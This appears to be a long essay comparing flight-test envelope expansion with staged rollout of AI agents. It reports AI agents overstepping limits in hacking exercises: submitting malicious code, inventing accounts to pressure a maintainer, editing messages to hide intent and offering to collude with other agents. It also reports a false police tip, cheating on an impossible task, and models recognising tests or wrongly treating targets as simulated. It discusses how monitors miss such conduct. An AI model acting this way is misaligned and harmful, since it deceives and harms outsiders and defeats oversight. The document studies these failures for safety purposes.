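| 100,000 | 18% |
| 500,000 | 63% |
| 1,500,000 | 95% |

A 24-hour review would have to produce and check more than 17 completions a second to reach 1.5 million. If the checker recognised only half the cases, the review would need 3 million. A large developer probably has enough computers for this, but it would struggle to make millions of test situations realistic and varied.

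If a company's agents produced 10 million completions a day in ordinary use, a behaviour with a rate of 2 in a million would occur about 20 times on the first day. A one-day review could therefore find no problems and a series of incidents could still follow soon afterwards, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

Counting failures is also a poor way to detect a trend. Suppose longer tasks double the rate of a behaviour from 2 to 4 per million completions, and the developer examines a million completions before the change and a million after. Chance would still leave the second count no higher than the first about 27 percent of the time. In the invented flutter test, the engineers saw damping fall from 0.037 to 0.022 without any failure, but a developer who counts failures has to let some happen at every step.

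### Tasks that differ in danger

The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, but the risk of real tasks varies. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

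Anthropic found a very different rate in a much larger search, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, or about one in 120 million transcripts.

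The two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. They cover different models and somewhat different behaviour, but they probably differ mainly because the model rarely had a chance to do anything similar in the 481 million transcripts. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

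Anthropic at first found only three of the four. It searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but missed a set in which the model also had access. A count can therefore be wrong because the people counting do not know which situations are dangerous.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a company's tasks is dangerous, and that the agent fails on a fifth of these and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 20 per million. A review of 150,000 tasks from the company's normal mix would include about 15 dangerous tasks and about three failures. A review of 10 million tasks that left out the dangerous ones would include no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 per million, less than a sixtieth of the true rate. If employees later gave the agent twice as many dangerous tasks, its failure rate would double even though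 the agent had not changed.

Flight testers calculate which combinations of weapons and fuel are most dangerous. AI developers would learn more from testing an agent on a few hundred well-chosen dangerous tasks than on a million ordinary ones, but they have no reliable way to calculate which ones to choose. Past incidents are a reasonable guide, though only to dangers that someone has already encountered.

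### A new model is closer to a new aircraft

A developer can expand an agent's autonomy gradually in some ways, such as by lengthening its tasks from 60 minutes to 70 or running 110 copies instead of 100, while keeping the model and its access the same. Access changes in jumps. An agent either has the password to a production database or doesn't, and its good behaviour without the password is weak evidence of how it will behave with it.

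Replacing the model is an even bigger change. It can alter the agent's abilities, habits and mistakes all at once, so it is more like introducing a new aircraft than flying the next test point. A test team would not take a new type of aircraft straight to the fastest speed its predecessor had reached. Employees can easily do the equivalent when they switch an agent to a new model, because the agent's tasks, tools and permissions stay in place.

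New models can also be much more capable than the ones they replace. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of normal progress in two months. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret. The article suggests that Anthropic also used more computing power for training.

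These jumps look smaller from inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who sees only the public models can argue for a single leap at Mythos, but Anthropic's unreleased models fill in the gaps and suggest a steadier acceleration. Developers also save snapshots of a model throughout training. They could give every snapshot the same tests and plot the results against the amount of training, which would take the place of airspeed. This is probably the closest they can get to a smooth approach to a new model's limits, though it would work less well if a late stage of training changed the model's behaviour abruptly.

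A step that is small in calendar time may still add a lot of risk. The X-2's last increase in speed was modest, but the aircraft had little stability left and Apt had to turn. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model that was significantly more capable than any before it and also used it more autonomously. If incidents become more frequent after two important changes like these are made together, the developer cannot easily tell which one caused the increase.

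Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz describes a series of biology tests in which each model does moderately better than the last. He expects that some future model will bring a sudden change, and doubts that this way of testing would reveal it in advance. He thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be that model.

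### METR's estimate of the pace

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing and computing data, and had interviewed about 15 employees.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on this index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

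METR thinks, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance may account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic tuned its models to the benchmarks or if its earlier progress was unusually slow. It also may not apply to loosely defined work, which includes much of what an unsupervised agent does.

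When AI progress speeds up, testing stages of the same length become larger steps. If a developer waits three months before each widening of its agents' access and progress doubles in pace, the models gain as much ability during each wait as they used to gain in six months. To keep the gain the same, the developer would have to finish each stage in six weeks. Some evidence would also arrive faster, because more agents produce more completions per day, but people may still need weeks to work out why an agent did something strange.

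Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour might have to speed up to explain the doubling. Progress in AI comes partly from growth in computing power, which has not sped up, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Software improvements depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

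Cotra's calculation is rough. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. If she is roughly right, each employee must now keep track of several days' worth of research every day, and has much less time to examine any one surprise.

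### Agents that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas an aircraft flutters at the same speed whether or not anyone is measuring it. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often recognise tests, and it also monitors them during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

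Recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on its models' choices with tools that examine their internal activity. An AI judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a definite choice or action. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the results:

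| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. That is a serious gap, because a model could notice every test and still behave exactly as it would at work. Anthropic in fact asks its models to do this.

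In the worst case, a model's behaviour in tests it recognises as tests is no evidence of how it will behave in real work. If a model behaved perfectly in 10,000 tests but recognised 95 percent of them, only the other 500 would count as evidence. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.6 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Even that bound assumes the 500 were typical, but they may be the simplest tests or the ones least like a dangerous situation.

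A model's awareness that it is being tested also limits what outside testers can learn. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and found so much of this awareness that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Good test results are ambiguous when a model may know it is being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers recreated UK AISI's July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Flutter engineers rarely face this ambiguity, because a measured rise in damping means the wing is better damped, as long as the wing is shaking hard enough to measure it.

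Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

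### Real work as a test

Internal use partly addresses the problem that models can recognise tests. An employee's unfinished program, with its odd file names and months of changes, looks less like a test than an invented scenario does. Real work with Mythos Preview supports this, since it revealed behaviour that the usual tests had missed. METR also gives real use some weight, and would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

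Testers can reproduce some of this realism. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in the standard version of the same software. UK AISI also ran tasks from its own staff's real coding sessions through the simulation, to distinguish signs of a test in the tasks from signs elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to four leading models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

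Testing an agent on real work has a different weakness, because its mistakes can do real harm. A developer learns from internal use only after it has exposed its systems to the agent. The method works well for finding common, minor mistakes, but poorly for disasters that would be unacceptable even once. Weeks without a major incident show that such incidents are infrequent, but not that the next expansion of access is safe.

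Models may also mistake real situations for tests. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the model had been told it was in a simulation but was breaking into real systems. Employees could create similar confusion by letting an agent move between practice systems and real ones that look alike.

### Blocked actions and near misses

Developers don't have to wait for harm if they can count warning signs that come before it, such as an agent's failed attempts to delete other people's files. Auto mode records such attempts whenever its classifier blocks an action.

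Attempts should be more common than successes, which makes them easier to count. During its training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions about five times as often as it succeeded. At the rates Anthropic measured, a developer would need about 6,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing an attempt, but 30,000 for the same chance of seeing a success. For rarer and more serious behaviour, the difference could be much greater.

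Nobody knows how reliably an agent's attempts predict harm, which is why Mythos Preview's attempts during training were so hard to interpret. Flight testers know the level of damping at which an aircraft is in danger, but there is no known equivalent for an agent's blocked commands per day.

A falling number of blocks is particularly hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved, employees may have given it easier work, or the classifier may be missing more dangerous commands. A developer can test the last explanation by regularly inserting known dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in its study of approvals, and checking that the classifier still catches them. This would be like shaking a wing to make sure that a quiet reading means the wing is well damped. The check covers only the kinds of danger the developer thinks to insert.

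A safeguard outside the agent can also reveal a near miss. In one UK AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases.

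Such warnings help only if people act on them. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. The pause closely resembles the practice at Edwards of suspending a test after an unexpected event. However, it followed attacks on real people, so any earlier signs had not been enough to prompt it.

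Warnings may also become harder to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A developer that plans to rely on near misses therefore has to keep checking that it could still detect them.

### Replaying and undoing

A failure is easier to replay in software than in flight. Outside a simulator, nobody could fly Apt's turn again from the moment the rocket stopped. A developer with a complete record of an agent's session can restore the files, return to the moment before the mistake and run the agent from there a hundred times.

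A developer can replay a strange event many times to estimate how often the agent repeats its mistake. If the agent repeats it in 20 of 100 runs, the situation is dangerous, and the developer can change one detail at a time to find out why. If the agent never repeats it in 100 runs, the true rate in that situation could still be as high as 3 percent, by the rule of three. Anthropic used recorded Claude Code sessions in a similar way to test Mythos Preview for destructive actions. A developer could also save every serious near miss and replay it with each new model before employees start using that model. These cases would provide some of the well-chosen dangerous tasks that a random sample lacks.

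Old records are useful even without a replay. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which let it find its fourth hacking incident in August 2026, about seven months after the incident happened. That was too late to affect decisions about that version of the model.

Replays are better at explaining a failure than at predicting the next one. Somebody has to notice the first failure before it can be replayed, and the copy has to be convincing enough for the model to behave as it did originally. Järviniemi and colleagues used simulated copies of UK AISI's exercise, so the model was right to believe that its targets were simulated, although it had been wrong in July. The researchers could study its reasoning in detail, but their copies could not fully reproduce the original exercise because they lacked its most important feature, the involvement of real people.

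Developers can undo some of an agent's actions, which is another advantage over flight testing. A programmer can restore deleted code from a saved version, and a company can go back to an older model within minutes. Developers can therefore take larger steps than test pilots can, provided that the agent works only on things they can restore. They cannot take back a password or confidential document that a stranger has already copied or read. Anthropic's August risk report sensibly assesses irreversible threats from internal use separately from reversible ones. A build-up could follow the same division by giving agents freedom over restorable work first and irreversible actions last.

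### Readings from inside the model

Interpretability might eventually provide the missing measurement. If researchers could find internal activity that reliably grows before an agent does something reckless, they could measure it in every session, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. Developers could then see a trend without counting failures.

Early versions of such instruments exist. Interpretability tools showed that Mythos models sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic also looked for the internal activity involved in destructive actions by Mythos Preview, and suppressed the activity associated with evaluation awareness to see what changed. This is an important advance on watching behaviour alone, because researchers can test whether the activity they measure affects what the model does.

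Unlike a damping ratio, these readings have no threshold set by physics. Flutter begins when damping falls to zero, whereas the cut-off of 6 in Anthropic's awareness scores comes from a scale that people wrote and an AI judge applied. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

Researchers could test a new instrument on past incidents, but there are few. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant ones with Mythos Preview. Even if the instrument had given clear warning before 30 out of 30, it could still miss up to 10 percent of similar incidents, by the rule of three. All 30 would also be incidents that somebody had noticed by other means. Researchers would have to repeat the test for the next model, in which the same internal activity might mean something else.

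## Who is harmed when a test goes wrong

Any test can fail without warning and hurt people nearby. Staged exposure protects the public only if the danger stays with the people who accepted it. Flight testers try to ensure this by flying over empty land, keeping crews small and setting rules about who may accept a risk on behalf of strangers. But an AI agent with an open internet connection can reach strangers as soon as it starts work.

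### Keeping the wreckage on the range

The dry lake at Muroc gave pilots somewhere to land, and the desert around it gave a falling aircraft little to hit. A test range has to be large because wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance, a part that breaks off in level flight at speed V and height h travels a distance

d = V√(2h/g)

before it reaches the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 250 metres per second and a height of 10,000 metres, d is about 11 kilometres. Air resistance shortens the path, especially for light pieces, but wind can carry those sideways.

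Demsher tells teams at Edwards to write a range safety plan if the aircraft is uncrewed or will release something, such as a bomb or a fuel tank. Military ranges generally also assess the risk themselves. If the range rates it higher than the safety review board did, the team has to tell the board and the commander, and the board may have to meet again.

Test teams also try to carry only the people they need on hazardous flights. Telemetry helps by letting engineers read the instruments from a control room instead of on board. Two of the four people killed in the G650 crash were flight test engineers.

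An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board, but it could still fly into a town if its operators lost control. Many therefore have a flight termination system, which can end the flight by stopping the engine, forcing the aircraft down or blowing it up. At Edwards, an uncrewed aircraft may not need one if its "hazard footprint", the area it could endanger, always stays inside the range and away from people and sensitive sites. The safety review decides whether the aircraft meets this condition. The review board also examines what the aircraft will do if it loses its radio link.

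Demsher treats danger to bystanders separately from danger to the aircraft. When a company expands the envelope of its own aircraft at Edwards, the supporting Air Force unit can write a single hazard analysis for collisions with the base's people and property or with outsiders. The analysis lists only the measures that protect them. A spin-recovery parachute meant to save the aircraft would belong in the company's own plan.

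### A commander who answers for the public

The commander of the test wing accepts the risk to the public from the facilities and airspace the wing controls. Normal flying on a military range needs no special mention in the safety plan. The plan should address public risk if the aircraft will pass through civil airspace, or if the test is so unusual for that range that it could endanger people outside it.

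Demsher gives the example of a flight from Edwards to the Navy's range at Point Mugu. If an Edwards unit runs the test, the commander who approved it is responsible for the public until the aircraft enters Point Mugu's airspace, when that range's commander takes over. If a contractor runs the test and only uses Edwards as a base, Edwards accepts the risk to the public within its military airspace, and another authority has to accept it elsewhere.

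The people under the route have not consented to the risk. A commander accepts it for them. This protects them less than consent would, but it means that an identifiable official had to consider them beforehand and can be held responsible afterwards.

The rules for lasers that could damage people's eyes go further. To fire one outdoors in an area not certified for it, a team needs approval from the officer in charge of the range, however low the test's overall risk rating. The team doesn't need that approval indoors, where no reflection can escape. The requirement depends on whether laser light could escape, so a team cannot avoid it by arguing that an accident is unlikely.

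### The crash at Farnborough

On 6 September 1952, a prototype jet fighter, the de Havilland DH.110, broke up in front of the crowd at the Farnborough air show in southern England. The pilot, John Derry, and his observer, Tony Richards, died along with 29 spectators. Derry had flown a DH.108, a type that killed several of his colleagues, faster than sound in 1948, so he understood the dangers of prototypes better than the spectators who had come to watch one.

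Derry had just dived past the speed of sound and was turning back over the airfield at roughly 450 knots when the outer part of a wing failed. Investigators blamed the stress of turning hard and rolling at the same time. An engine and other wreckage fell among the spectators.

The same accident over an empty range would probably have killed only the crew, and the engineers could have learned just as much from it. De Havilland was showing the aircraft off, so the crowd got entertainment in return for the risk. Spectators gave a kind of consent by buying tickets to the air show, but none of them could have known how much reserve strength the wing had.

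The organisers did not stop the show, and another test pilot, Neville Duke, soon took off and flew a Hawker Hunter faster than sound. Britain later required display jets to stay at least 230 metres from the crowd in straight flight and 450 metres away while manoeuvring. By the formula above, a heavy part that breaks off at 450 knots and a height of 500 feet could travel about 1.3 kilometres, so the crowd's safety also depends on whether the aircraft is pointing at them when it fails.

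### Mythos 5 and a real software project

UK AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026 also endangered people outside the test, who did not know about it. The testers had given the agents real internet access because a human attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

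Most of the trouble came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented people to press for the code's approval, and sent harmful files to strangers. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

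UK AISI found no resulting harm, but outsiders deserve much of the credit. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a sealed-off environment. The institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. They went unnoticed for up to three days because nobody was watching the exercise as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team, through its general monitoring, noticed data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

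UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The Edwards rule that a changed aircraft can invalidate an old hazard analysis would have required it to reassess the risk with each new model.

During the incident, UK AISI also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It paused the riskiest hacking tests for about two months, until it had finished the first phase of its security work. Testers must now justify internet access instead of assuming it.

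Anthropic's own hacking exercises had worse consequences for people who had no part in them. Anthropic reports that in one of the four break-ins it found in its records, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another break-in, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

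### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access key. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

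In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

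A list of forbidden actions protects outsiders only from the harms its author thought of. A test range doesn't depend on such a list, because an engine, a bomb or a whole aircraft would fall on the same empty land. The nearest equivalent for this test would have been to let the model practise on saved copies of the web pages, with no connection to the real sites.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. No investigator had received it, so it did almost no practical harm. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". A believable false tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion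 at an innocent person.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The restriction was broader than UK AISI's pause, which covered only the riskiest hacking tests. It did not apply to the agents that employees use for daily work, even though Anthropic had found unintended actions there too.

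### Why internal use may be a high-risk stage

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, argued that a developer's internal use of a new model is itself a major source of risk, even though trying a model on staff before releasing it seems cautious. Companies will use the most advanced models they build before anyone else has them, and the report found almost no rules for this stage at the time. The two main risks it described were that a model with harmful goals could escape human control by taking part in AI research, and that a company could gain great power from its models without outsiders noticing.

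A customer's agent may be able to damage the customer's files, but an agent used inside an AI developer may also work on training code, security systems and the next model. Anthropic recognised in its April 2026 risk update that a model could tamper with such systems in ways that make serious harm more likely later.

An AI agent that introduced a hidden flaw into a training program or a monitor could affect a model released to the public months later. The people harmed would then be customers who had nothing to do with the original test, and investigators might struggle to trace the cause. Nothing similar can happen in a flight test. When the X-2 crashed, the wind tunnels, the simulator and the plans for the X-15 remained intact.

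Outsiders also see little of what happens inside an AI developer. A crash near an airfield is hard to hide, but the Philadelphia police had no way of knowing that an AI model had written to them. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. The institute wants to help the industry agree on good practice for this without imposing requirements.

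A developer may also run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, the developer can expect about one a day, and ten or more on the same day less than once in a million days. If a single misleading instruction makes every copy fail together, the average can be the same, but about once in three years all 1,000 will fail on the same day, which would overwhelm staff who can deal with one failure a day.

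AI models are also less useful for checking each other's work when they share faults. If an agent puts a dangerous flaw into one code change in 1,000, and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of such flaws, one change in 10,000 will contain a flaw that gets through. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and overlooks the same things, the figure could be close to one in 1,000. The real figure for copies is probably in between, since a reviewer looks at the code differently and has different instructions.

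### What a developer can see and stop

Developers can reply that they know their models better than any customer does, can watch every action and can withdraw a model at once. Unlike public release, internal use also keeps the model away from strangers who would deliberately misuse it.

Some of the evidence supports them. UK AISI shut down its exercise within an hour of noticing a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries hard to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to a flight termination system. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the behaviour from its earlier break-ins and found that they caught it reliably.

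Being able to watch every action is useful only if a person or a reliable program is watching. Anthropic had the transcript of its earliest break-in for months before it noticed anything wrong.

Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic's newer monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Knowing the model well was not enough either. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real.

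Testers may also remove protections that ordinary customers have. UK AISI and Anthropic both ran their hacking exercises without the filters that block cyberattacks in released models. Anthropic found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three break-ins it studied in depth, and that auto mode would have stopped two. Because the public versions were better protected than those under test, the incidents are more alarming as evidence about tests than about released models.

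Hacking exercises are an extreme case, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to attack anything. For everyday internal use, the developer's reply is strongest where agents can reach only systems that the company owns and can restore. It is weakest where agents have a live internet connection or can change the next model, because withdrawing an agent won't retrieve copied data or remove a flaw from a model already trained.

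### Consent and motive

Test pilots applied for their work and knew colleagues who had died doing it, but their consent was imperfect. Ambition and military discipline could make it hard to refuse a flight. The G650 crew were relying on a wrong estimate of when the wing would stall, so they took a larger risk than they had agreed to. Still, a pilot who doubted the next test point had a strong motive to speak up, because their own life was at risk.

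An employee who gives an agent too much access is unlikely to be hurt. The employer may lose files or computing time, and the other likely victims are people such as the software maintainer and the Philadelphia police. An AI agent is therefore more like an uncrewed aircraft than a piloted one. The person at the controls is safe, but the people below need range boundaries, termination systems and a commander who is accountable for their safety.

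A company that weighs only its own losses can take risks that are bad overall. Suppose giving agents wider access would save a developer $1 million but carry a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $200 million in total. If the developer would pay $50 million of that, its expected loss is $500,000, so the change looks worthwhile to the developer. But the expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $2 million, twice the benefit.

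Developers have strong reasons to prevent such accidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and co-wrote its 2025 report, says in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to avoid building models that behave like this. He takes their failure as a sign that the problem is hard. Companies probably have stronger incentives to prevent public scandals than small harms that outsiders may never connect with them.

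Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses more on the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker, adding that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. This doesn't excuse the model, which deceived people without being told to. But the testers chose to connect it to the internet, and they made that choice for everyone it could reach.

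Before human security testers try to break into a company's computers, they normally get written permission from the owner that specifies which systems they may attack. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions never specified which systems the model could attack. UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear with earlier models that this instruction was needed.
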